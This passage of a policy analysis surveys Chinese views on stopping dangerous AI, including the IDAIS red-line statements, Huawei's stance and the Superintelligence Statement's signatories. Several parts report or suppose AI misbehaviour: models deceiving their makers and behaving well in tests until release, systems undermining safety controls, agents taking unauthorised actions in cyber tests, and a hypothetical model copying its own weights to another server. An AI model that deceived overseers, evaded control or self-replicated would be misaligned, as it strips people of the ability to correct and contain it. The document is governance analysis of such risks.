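Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, one of their options for models in the yellow zone. They reserve full publication for the green zone, where the remaining risk must be acceptable even if someone modifies the model for malicious purposes. They do not explain how a model moves from yellow to green when its abilities stay the same. Without such a rule, a developer could treat the end of a waiting period as proof that the model was safe. In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release until a new evaluation. If a model enters that zone after publication, only the companies that host copies and the people who defend computer systems can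 still respond.

Another part of their framework would make it easier to justify a release. Tse and colleagues want developers to compare an open model with what people can already get, because a model that adds little to existing tools adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single model, but if each company compares its model with its rivals' latest release, the accepted level of danger can keep rising in small steps. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers regularly review the combined effect of successive releases.

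They leave out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. A model could develop goals of its own in either case, so their reasoning seems right about how the danger begins, but it is more doubtful about what happens afterwards, since nobody can switch off every downloaded copy.

### Catching up first

Huawei gave the clearest answer of any large Chinese company to Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown. *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 快科技, reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said people in China probably felt the risks of AI much less than people in the American industry did. He thought Chinese developers' first priority was still to catch up faster. He said they would really sense the dangers only when their models were advanced enough, and would then naturally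 reach the same judgement as the leading American companies.

Xu also wanted to balance developing AI with managing its risks. His argument is about timing, so Chinese companies might still support a slowdown later. Scott Singer had also thought they might change their minds. But a company that waits until it has caught up will find out how dangerous the technology is by building it. Huawei also sells AI chips, and a slowdown in training would reduce demand for them.

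Z.AI had reached Xu's turning point in at least one field before he spoke. Its model had caught up with leading American ones at finding software flaws, and the company had noticed an unexpected danger. In response, it delayed publication, improved the safeguards and helped write guidance for other developers.

Opinion in China had not moved much further by December. In *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Kanchwala (2026) reported that Chinese AI experts had again rejected slowing down and wanted innovation to continue alongside safety measures and international cooperation. Kanchwala attributes this view to experts, not the government, although the headline refers to "Chinese Leaders".

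## What have Chinese scientists agreed with Western colleagues?

Chinese experts may have rejected a slowdown in late 2026, but some of China's best-known computer scientists had already signed stronger statements about stopping dangerous AI. The statements came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting in October 2023 with Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the meetings, takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Participants have issued a joint statement on limiting the most advanced systems at the end of each of the five meetings, but the limits they want have changed a great deal.

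### Ditchley: shutting down every copy

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 31 October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. In its statement, IDAIS (2023) recommended red lines that would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including all its copies, if it crossed one. Governments would work together to make sure they could always carry out such a shutdown. The proposal went further than the stop button Ambassador Zhang Jun had suggested three months earlier, because it made stopping compulsory.

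The signatories agreed on consequences for crossing red lines but did not list the lines. Under their proposals, developers would have to satisfy regulators that a model would not cross a red line, both before release and, for the most advanced models, during training. Developers would also have to register any model above a certain capability threshold and let outside auditors examine its safety and security. Governments would monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents.

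Registration would extend to open-source copies and derivatives. But anyone can download open-source models, so the termination rule would work for them only if regulators acted before the developer published the weights.

### Beijing: five red lines

The participants drew up the missing list at their second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five red lines, and the signatories expected to add more:

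1. Self-copying and self-improvement. A system should not be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. The rule also covers building new systems as capable as itself or more so.
2. Power seeking. No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
3. Weapons. No system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
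4. Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
5. Deception. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines, or is likely to.

The organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes this as a proposal for "prohibiting the development" of such systems. That is accurate for the rules on replication, cyberattacks and deception, which cover what a system can do. A model that could copy itself would break the rule even if it stayed on its developer's servers. The rule on power seeking is looser because it covers only what a system does, so a company could build a model capable of seizing power as long as the model never tried to. A company might also satisfy the rule on weapons by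 controlling who uses the model.

Even the rule on self-improvement is loose. It lets companies use AI to help build its successors, as they already do, if humans approve and take part. An engineer who approved a thousand changes a day without reading them would arguably meet that condition.

To enforce the red lines, governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Regulators can estimate computing power before a run begins, but they have to test the model to discover most of its capabilities. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a red line, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

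The main sanction is to exclude countries from global markets if their AI rules don't meet shared standards, "as determined by an international audit". The auditors would judge each country's regulations, not individual models. Beijing would probably find this hard to accept, since it insists on respect for sovereignty and the audit would make Chinese companies' exports depend on foreigners' judgment of Chinese law.

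### Venice: warnings before the line

At the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the participants focused on how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). One difficulty was that a ban on an ability, such as self-copying, is of little use unless people can foresee the ability before a model has it.

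IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, which work much like the Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines. Once a model passed one, the developer would have to submit a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system is safe, and states "could require" independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment. This is the clearest provision in the five statements for pausing a training run before a model crosses a red line, but the wording makes it optional for states.

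How often such a pause happened would depend on what counts as a good safety case, and two published versions of the statement differ on this. The AGORA archive's copy requires a quantitative analysis that "would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe. The version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* requires the developer to demonstrate "a low probability of harm". The first standard could be much stricter, because scientists disagree about whether anyone can make very advanced AI safe. If developers had to convince nearly all of them, it might amount to a ban. Under the second standard, a regulator could choose an acceptable probability.

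The signatories also wanted states to adopt "tripwires", along with model registration and incident reporting, through a new international body. They did not say which abilities would set off a tripwire or what would happen next. For the longer term, they wanted an international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". This is the closest the dialogues have come to a call for a general prohibition, though the signatories gave no date for it or conditions for lifting it.

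They gave more detail on how to check compliance. Independent auditors would have access to a developer's staff, systems and records. Later, audit trails in software and mechanisms built into AI chips might let states verify one another's declarations of large training runs. Automated checks could also shut down a model used outside the conditions assumed in its safety case.

### Shanghai: evidence of deception

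The fourth meeting ended in Shanghai on 25 July 2025, the day before that year's WAIC opened. The signatories warned that some current AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, noted that earlier statements had mostly described such risks as future ones.

The signatories demanded that governments require developers to test their most advanced models thoroughly and to monitor them before and after release. They also called on the international community to establish "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification, and on researchers to work on systems that are safe by design, instead of adding safeguards later.

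The organisers say the new red lines cover "actions AI must never take", whereas most of the Beijing list was about abilities. Inspectors can look for evidence that a model has copied itself, but it is much harder to show that a model couldn't do so if it tried. The new lines are therefore easier to verify, but they would let a developer keep a model capable of crossing them.

The warning about current systems also raises the possibility that some models had already crossed the Beijing line on deception. If so, the Ditchley rule would have required developers to shut down every copy, which was not among the three demands in Shanghai. But the Beijing line applies only to systems that can "consistently" mislead people, and a handful of examples may not prove that. Nobody had said how often a model must deceive its makers to meet that standard.

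The Beijing line on cyberattacks leaves a similar gap. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary by a Tsinghua scholar (Dong, 2026), mentions 19 unauthorised actions that AI agents took during cyber tests at Britain's AI Security Institute. The actions caused no known harm, so they don't show that the models could cause losses serious enough to cross the line. A regulator who waited for proof of that ability might get it from a real attack.

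### London: a legal compact

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the participants' statement in English and Chinese. The statement is mainly about what criminals and terrorists might do with AI. The signatories expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and thought biological misuse would follow soon after. Loss of control, the main worry in Shanghai, appears only as one of the "broader set of risks ahead".

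Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds for cyber capabilities. If a model reached one, its developer would have to get it tested and delay its release. The signatories want a "legal compact" to require this because they do not think voluntary promises are enough. This is the clearest capability trigger in the series and the mildest, since it affects only release. The signatories add that the delays would not have to be permanent, but would give people time to assess the risk and fix vulnerabilities, which matters most for open-weight models. Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3 four months later, but voluntarily and for only two weeks.

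On biology, the signatories suggest levels of oversight like those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Authorities would test potentially dangerous models early, so that developers were not the only judges. They say only vetted researchers should have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities until better defences exist. Taken literally, this would stop anyone from publishing the weights of a model with those capabilities, but for open models the signatories instead recommend filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

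The Chinese version of CnAISDA's 2025 proposal omits the early-warning thresholds found in the English version. The Chinese version of the London statement includes the whole trigger, with words for "threshold" (阈值), "trigger" (触发) and "legal compact" (法律契约), but it mistranslates "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

### Prohibitions and triggers together

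| Statement | What would stop | What sets it off | Who decides | How compliance is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | The system and all its copies | Crossing a red line, with none yet listed | Regulators | Registration, outside audits, monitoring of data centres |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Development and use of systems that cross a red line | Any of five abilities or behaviours; registration begins at a computing or capability threshold | National regulators, following shared standards | Proof from developers; an international audit of each country's rules |
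| Venice, September 2024 | Further training or deployment | Passing an early-warning threshold without an approved safety case | National authorities, perhaps with independent experts | Audits, and later checks through software and chips |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Actions that AI must never take | Crossing a verifiable red line | The international community, with a body to coordinate standards | Required testing and monitoring |
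| London, April 2026 | Wider release, for a time | Passing a cyber capability threshold | Governments and developers together | Testing by national evaluators, under a legal compact |

The Beijing red lines on abilities are narrow prohibitions that apply from the start. A developer would not be allowed to build a self-copying model, even with a promise to look after it. The thresholds are triggers, because a developer may continue until a model reaches them. In Venice, the signatories placed a threshold before each red line so that regulators would start checking before a model reached the forbidden ability.

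The IDAIS rules differ from the Superintelligence Statement, which would prohibit a general level of ability. Under them, a company could in principle build superintelligence if humans approved every step and the company could prove that it would cross no red line. In 2024 the Venice signatories wrote that the science needed to control such systems did not yet exist. A regulator who accepted this would refuse every application, which would have much the same effect as a ban.

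### A model that can almost copy itself

Suppose a company is halfway through training an advanced model. In a sealed test network, the model breaks into another server and copies its own weights there, but it cannot run the copy until an engineer corrects one command. The company wants to train the model for two more months and then publish the weights.

Under the Ditchley rules, the company would have to convince a regulator during training that the model would not cross a red line. The statement lists no red lines, so the regulator would first have to decide that self-copying was one. If the model later crossed the line, the company would have to shut down every copy, which it could do now but not after publishing the model.

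Self-copying is the first item on the Beijing list. The model hasn't crossed that line yet because it still needs an engineer's help to copy itself. But the company would have to show that the model would still need help after two more months of training, and it probably couldn't. A strict regulator would therefore stop the training, even if the company promised never to release the model. The company might object that a human had approved the copying, since its own engineers had told the model to do it. Regulators would still need to find out what the model could do without approval.

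The Venice thresholds are designed for near misses like this one. The company would have to submit a safety case, and if the government had adopted the optional rule, the company would have to pause training until independent experts approved the safety case. It might persuade them by showing that it could train the skill out of the model, but if it could not persuade them, the model would remain unfinished.

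The Shanghai red lines would matter less at this point, because the model has not copied itself outside a test. The company would have to keep testing and monitoring the model.

The London statement has no threshold for self-replication, but a model that can break into a server might well pass its cyber threshold. The company would then have to delay releasing the model for download while testers examined it and defenders used it to fix their own systems, though training could continue. Under the Beijing or Venice rules, the same near miss could stop the training run.

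### The Chinese signatories

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, have signed all five statements. Signatories from Chinese institutions rose from four at Ditchley to 13 in Beijing, about half the total. Two of the newcomers were Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, the cabinet adviser. Both signed again in Venice and Shanghai. Fu, Xue and Yao are the leading figures in CnAISDA, which may explain why the network's English proposal of February 2025 included early-warning thresholds. All three had endorsed such thresholds in Venice five months earlier.

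Other regular signatories include Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, and Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Both signed the first three statements.

Several signatories have worked for companies:

- Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.AI), signed in Beijing, two months before his company made the Seoul commitments. Tang Jie, its chief scientist, signed in Venice.
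- Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed in Beijing.
- Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI security firm RealAI, signed in Beijing and Shanghai.
- Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed in Shanghai.

Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei appears among the signatories of the first four statements.

The Shanghai signatories closest to the government came from CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy. A copy of the IDAIS website lists Wei Kai, who directs its AI institute, and Hu Naying, who works there. Wei also chairs the general working group of the AIIA, whose company commitments do not mention stopping. Hu later wrote the October 2026 article on Xinhua's website about models that had attacked real systems. She recommended independent testing of highly autonomous models before release, which is close to the first demand in Shanghai. Hu, who advises regulators,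 has therefore argued for part of the Shanghai programme in the state press, though one article doesn't prove that the meeting influenced the institute.

### What officials did with the statements

On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of 01.AI. According to the press release, the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". The organisers did not name the officials, for whom praise would have been easy because they were hosts and the statement was not binding. After the Shanghai meeting, the scientists again presented their statement to senior officials and executives, but the organisers did not report a response.

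Around the same time, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had also signed, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. During WAIC, Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Chen spoke of "coordinating development with safety", and Long said China attached great importance to both. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, but the official summaries do not specify which risks they discussed. The meetings are stronger evidence that the scientists had access to senior officials than that those officials agreed with their red lines.

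Chinese institutions have willingly publicised the dialogues. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) reposts an account of the Venice statement, and its *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports the signing in London. Officials evidently don't consider the subject too sensitive for a leading state university to promote. Yao argued in Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* that Shanghai could become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance. Local officials can support that ambition without accepting any limit on Chinese models.

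*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, goes further, stating that unofficial texts such as the Ditchley and Beijing statements "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations", meaning talks between governments. Some of China's later proposals do resemble the scientists'. For example, the Venice signatories wanted countries to recognise one another's safety frameworks, and the Action Plan of 2025 includes mutual recognition of safety assessments. But mutual recognition is common in trade and standards policy, so Chinese officials could easily have arrived at it without the scientists. The Action Plan has no red lines or capability thresholds.

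Two developments in 2026 are also close to what the scientists had requested. In May, a month after the London meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. In September, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported on the proposed notification system for AI incidents. The Venice signatories had wanted incident reporting together with tripwires. The governments took up only the reporting, which both had reasons to want without any prompting from scientists.

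### Whom the statements represent

No government has adopted any of the five statements. The AGORA archive labels the Ditchley, Beijing and Venice texts "enacted", which means only that IDAIS issued them. China is not unusual in this respect. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that AI governance in those jurisdictions poorly matches the international debate on red lines, which would require developers to show before release that a model lacks a specified dangerous capability.

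The Chinese signatories are also a self-selected group. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced Chinese interest in AI safety to a small number of scientists in the late 2010s, and the same names keep appearing on international statements. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory all sat on the steering committee for *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report whose contributors spoke only for themselves. Someone who counted the declarations could easily overestimate how many Chinese scientists support them. People who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to attend such meetings, so unanimity among attendees is weak evidence of opinion in the wider field.

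Gardels compared the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. Those conferences were also unofficial, and they helped prepare the way for several arms-control treaties. Gardels called the AI scientists "disinterested", but some of them had a stake in the outcome. Tang of Zhipu and Sam Bowman of Anthropic both signed the Venice statement, and their employers would have to obey the rules it proposed. Their signatures make the statement less independent, but also suggest that some people inside AI companies could accept needing outside approval for training.

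A joint text also doesn't show which participants wanted each provision. Chinese participants may have pushed for the Ditchley termination rule, or accepted it in exchange for the sentence on sharing safety advances widely. Either way, they signed on to a rule that no Chinese official has endorsed.

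## Which Chinese scientists back a ban on superintelligence, and does the state listen?

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who helped found the IDAIS dialogues, went further in October 2025 by signing the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a ban based on an AI's general level of ability, not just on particular abilities. The Chinese government has not endorsed the statement, and some scientists with equally good official connections oppose even a slowdown.

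### What would lift the ban

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it, both of which must be met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and the public must strongly support building it.

The signatories do not say how many scientists make a consensus, who would count them, or whose public has to agree. According to Hardin, the institute released the statement with a poll of Americans, in which 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported the existing lack of regulation. But a worldwide ban could hardly depend on American opinion, and public support would be difficult to measure in China, where the state controls the news that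 people read about AI.

The ban's scope is also not quite clear. The statement's introduction describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release uses "most cognitive tasks", which is a lower bar. A system that beat everyone at science and programming but was poor at negotiating might be allowed under the first definition and banned under the second.

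The institute's earlier letter, in March 2023, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which would have affected the next generation of chatbots. In May, the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, released a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction "a global priority" but did not ask anyone to stop anything. *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*, an essay supporting the 2025 text, places that text between the two. A Chinese company could comply with the 2025 text and keep releasing chatbots and agents, as long as none of its projects might plausibly produce a superintelligence.

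The same essay reports that Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, thinks that only a global body with enormous power could enforce such a ban, and that requiring proof of safety first would stop much of today's research. The second objection is harder to answer, because scientists may be unable to agree that a system is safe without studying something close to it. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, replied that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". His reply is a good defence of a public statement, but Chinese negotiators would want the definitions before agreeing to a treaty.

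### Who signed

More than 800 people had signed the statement when the institute released it on 22 October 2025. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* named Yao and Zhang among them. The total later passed 71,000, including 5,000 signatures from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, but it does not show how many signatories are Chinese.

The Future of Life Institute newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also names Yao, along with Peng Zhang, an AI company executive. This could be Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.AI, who signed the Beijing red lines in 2024. But the name is common and the newsletter does not identify the company, so it would be unwise to count Z.AI's chief executive as a supporter of the ban.

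It is less clear whether Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xue Lan of Tsinghua signed the 2025 statement. Both have publicly warned about superintelligence, and Zeng discussed it at length in an interview prompted by the statement, but the published interview does not mention a signature. MIRI's memo lists Zeng as a signatory of the 2023 pause letter and the extinction statement, but does not mention the 2025 statement. This is only weak evidence that Zeng did not sign, because the memo also omits Yao's signature, which would have helped MIRI's case.

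The table shows what is known about the main names. "Unconfirmed" does not mean that a person refused to sign.

| Scientist | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao, Tsinghua | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Signed |
| Zhang Ya-Qin, Tsinghua | Unconfirmed | Signed | Signed |
| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed |
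| Xue Lan, Tsinghua | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Zhan Xianyuan, Tsinghua | Unconfirmed | Signed | Unconfirmed |

When the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement, the *Statement on AI Risk*, in 2023, TechNode counted three Chinese experts among more than 370 signatories: Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhan. The statement also lists Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, who may have signed later. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also signed, and went on building more powerful models. Zhang Ya-Qin could therefore have signed in 2023 while opposing any halt. His 2025 signature is much better evidence that he supports a ban.

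There is little evidence about wider Chinese opinion. In April 2023, an AI ethics centre that Zeng directs published a survey on its website, *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”*. The researchers noted that some Chinese professionals had signed the pause letter but that nobody had yet studied what Chinese academics, companies and the public thought of it. The survey was about a six-month pause, so it cannot show whether people in China would support a ban on superintelligence. Chinese models have also improved greatly since then.

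### Why they are worried

Yao's main concern is deception. In June 2025 he warned that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," a remark MIRI quotes from the South China Morning Post. He also asked people to pay attention to "existential risks" from AI. If he is right about deception, the statement's first condition becomes very hard to meet, because scientists judge a model largely by how it behaves in tests, and a model that can deceive them could behave well until its developer releases it.

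Zhang's most recent joint warning was about people using AI for attacks. Tsinghua University's notice of the April 2026 London dialogue, which Zhang attended, has AI-driven attacks in its title. Such attacks are a good reason to restrict models that can hack or help make a pathogen, but a weaker reason to ban superintelligence in particular, because much less capable systems can already help attackers. Zhang has also signed all the IDAIS statements, some of which treat loss of control as a separate danger.

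Zeng has argued for caution at greatest length. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding some might take decades. In 2024 he compared how a superintelligence would see humans to how humans see ants. Both remarks are in MIRI's memo.

Zeng is more careful in his February 2026 interview in China Daily, *Superintelligence development* (2026). He thinks developers can handle familiar problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation by attacking their own models, fixing them and testing again. He does not expect this to work for superintelligence. Developers now teach models human values mostly by having people rate the models' answers, and Zeng thinks this method will probably fail once a system is far more intelligent than its raters. Even a small difference between its goals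 and human values could then grow into a catastrophe.

As a remedy, Zeng hopes that a superintelligence could develop its own "moral intuition, empathy and altruism" rather than depend on rules imposed from outside. Nobody knows how to build this, and a developer would have trouble proving that a system's apparent altruism was real. But his hope shows that he does not want superintelligence banned forever. He would rather "slow down a bit" and get the foundations right first than chase quick success and risk an irreversible disaster.

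"A bit" is much weaker than a prohibition. Zeng also said that the countries with the most advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent "reckless development of superintelligence in the absence of rules", which would include both the United States and China. He wanted an effective international institution to coordinate AI governance, but did not describe its powers.

### On Capitol Hill with Bernie Sanders

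Zeng and Xue both spoke at a public meeting on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired in Washington in April 2026. The other speakers were Tegmark and David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. MIRI dates the event to 29 April and the Institute for AI International Governance's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) to 30 April, probably because of the time difference between Washington and Beijing.

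According to the institute, all four speakers thought advanced AI could plausibly become uncontrollable and that people might be underestimating the risk. Zeng said there was neither scientific evidence nor "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to rule out catastrophe. The Superintelligence Statement's first condition covers almost exactly this point, so anyone who accepted both Zeng's assessment and the statement's terms would have to support keeping the ban in place.

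Xue spoke mostly about cooperation. He called existing international agreements on AI "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". He proposed "safe zones" where American and Chinese researchers could develop safety technology together, recognise each other's standards and monitor risks. These zones are practical and could begin without a treaty, but they would not stop either country from training a more powerful model.

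Xue also described China's approach to regulation as "learning-by-doing", in which the government starts with broad principles, then writes basic regulations, and adds targeted rules as the technology develops. This works well enough for chatbots, whose mistakes regulators can correct. Signatories of the Superintelligence Statement want the opposite order, in which people know that a system is safe before anyone builds it. Xue had endorsed early-warning thresholds in Venice, so he is open to stopping in some cases, but his remarks in Washington don't amount to support for a ban.

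Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence that September. The institute's account of the April meeting does not mention a ban, even though the founder of the group campaigning for one was on the panel.

### The scientists who oppose slowing down

The opposition was just as public at a forum that Tsinghua co-hosted in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026. The panellists were responding to new essays in which Amodei and Altman said their companies had slowed some of their own work. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, as saying "development is paramount". Gao did not want restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another".

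Gao made an exception for systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives. This large exception covers much of what worries Yao and Zeng. Gao's rule would also restrict a superintelligence that rewrote its own goals, but it might not restrict one that kept the goals its makers gave it, even if those goals were badly chosen.

The rule also requires someone to identify these systems in time. Xue, who moderated the panel, pointed out that the leading companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set. If so, a restriction aimed only at such models could come too late.

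Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, thought that evidence and market forces should determine the pace of AI, not a few chief executives. He wanted AI safety to work like civil aviation, with strict requirements for companies and plenty of room for new technology. Applying aviation's standard would tighten China's rules, because an aircraft maker has to convince a regulator that a new design is safe before it carries passengers, and no Chinese rule requires developers to do this for an AI model's dangerous abilities. But aviation rules developed over decades of accidents that society survived, and it might not survive an accident with a superintelligence.

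In Faisal's account, Gao and Gong objected to slowing down, but neither argued that superintelligence would be safe. The state-affiliated think tank that had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority came closer to doubting the danger, because it did not expect superintelligent systems soon.

Gong had given a related reason for calm at Davos in January. According to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026), he said the government's AI+ plan aims to spread AI through the economy, not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks. If China is not trying to build even that, it would give up little for now by accepting a ban on superintelligence, but its officials would also have little reason to spend time negotiating one.

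Chinese companies are more ambitious than this suggests. GDN Online reported that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a different person from Andrew Yao, thought it highly likely that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within three to five years. He named a lack of advanced chipmaking tools as the obstacle. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, he has also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, "a very plain idea".

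The same post reports that Zhipu, now Z.AI, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In 2024, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement, under which no system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The company could still comply if its engineers approved each step, but "fully" suggests that their role would gradually shrink.

The post describes Chinese companies as becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to match people but do not yet take superintelligence seriously. This is one writer's impression, but it would help explain why so few Chinese executives have backed a ban. Someone who doesn't expect superintelligence has no reason to fear it, and may see a campaign against it as an excuse to hold back ordinary AI.

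### Access to the leadership

The best evidence that Chinese leaders hear from AI scientists is the Politburo's April 2025 study session, where Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed members. The official summary mentions risk warning and emergency response, but officials could have taken that language from their own diplomats rather than from Zheng, since Ambassador Zhang Jun had asked for much the same at the UN almost two years earlier.

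Zheng warned publicly about AI three months after the briefing. According to Concordia AI, his speech at WAIC that July was mainly about a new kind of AI that can understand goals, make plans and work with other agents, and one slide dealt with safety. Zheng argued that AI was already showing some ability to improve itself, and that once it controlled its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that deploying AI faster might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight.

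Zheng's second warning is close to an argument against racing, and the leadership had chosen to hear from him. But he had not spoken publicly about the dangers of the most advanced AI before July, so it is impossible to tell whether he gave the Politburo the same message in April. He may have reached this view later or kept to safer subjects in front of Xi.

Other scientists have regular channels to the government. The Carnegie Endowment describes Xue, Yao and Fu Ying as "policy entrepreneurs", people who use their standing to promote ideas to officials. Zeng sits on the national committee for the governance of new-generation AI, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's profile *Yi Zeng* (2025).

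Yao, Xue and Zeng hold positions that let their views reach the government, but opponents of a slowdown do too. Gao belongs to China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, so officials can get opposite advice from equally distinguished people.

### What state media will print

State media have given Zeng's views a lot of space. Peng Fei, a commentator at People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, interviewed him about superintelligence. China Daily added that the views "don't necessarily represent those of China Daily", a standard disclaimer that lets a newspaper print an opinion without endorsing it. The Global Times had also published Zeng's warning to the Security Council in 2023.

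The interview suited official policy. Zeng praised the Global AI Governance Initiative, supported the UN's new bodies and wanted to coordinate development with safety, as Chinese leaders say they do. An article that demanded an immediate halt at Chinese companies would have been a much harder test of what editors will allow. China Daily is also an English-language newspaper with many foreign readers, so its choice of articles may reflect how Beijing wants to appear abroad.

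Chinese readers have seen even starker warnings. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a Global Times report that Guangming Online carried on 10 September 2026. The report described a warning from three Anthropic researchers that AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade, although they did not think the danger was imminent. Three days later, the Global Times called the essay by Anthropic's chief executive a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper was evidently willing to report that AI might kill everyone, but became hostile when the warning came with plans to restrict China's access to chips.

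### What has reached official documents

Some of the scientists' warnings have since appeared in more authoritative documents. The warning about self-improving AI in TC260's Framework 3.0 is very close to what Zheng said at WAIC fourteen months earlier. The drafters may have had his speech in mind, but by then people around the world were discussing self-improving AI, and there was more evidence from models to discuss.

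According to jacquesthibs, the Party's theory journal Qiushi warned in November that an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) could produce AI whose goals conflict with what people want, and that such AI might endanger humanity's existence. Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie researcher who has written on China's safety framework, called this the strongest statement on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

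Rebecca Arcesati doubted in July whether China's leaders worry about AI with goals of its own. The Qiushi article discusses that concern, and it closely resembles Zeng's argument in February about small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values. Arcesati's doubt is now harder to maintain, at least about the editors of the Party's main journal. Some readers may still take the article as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy.

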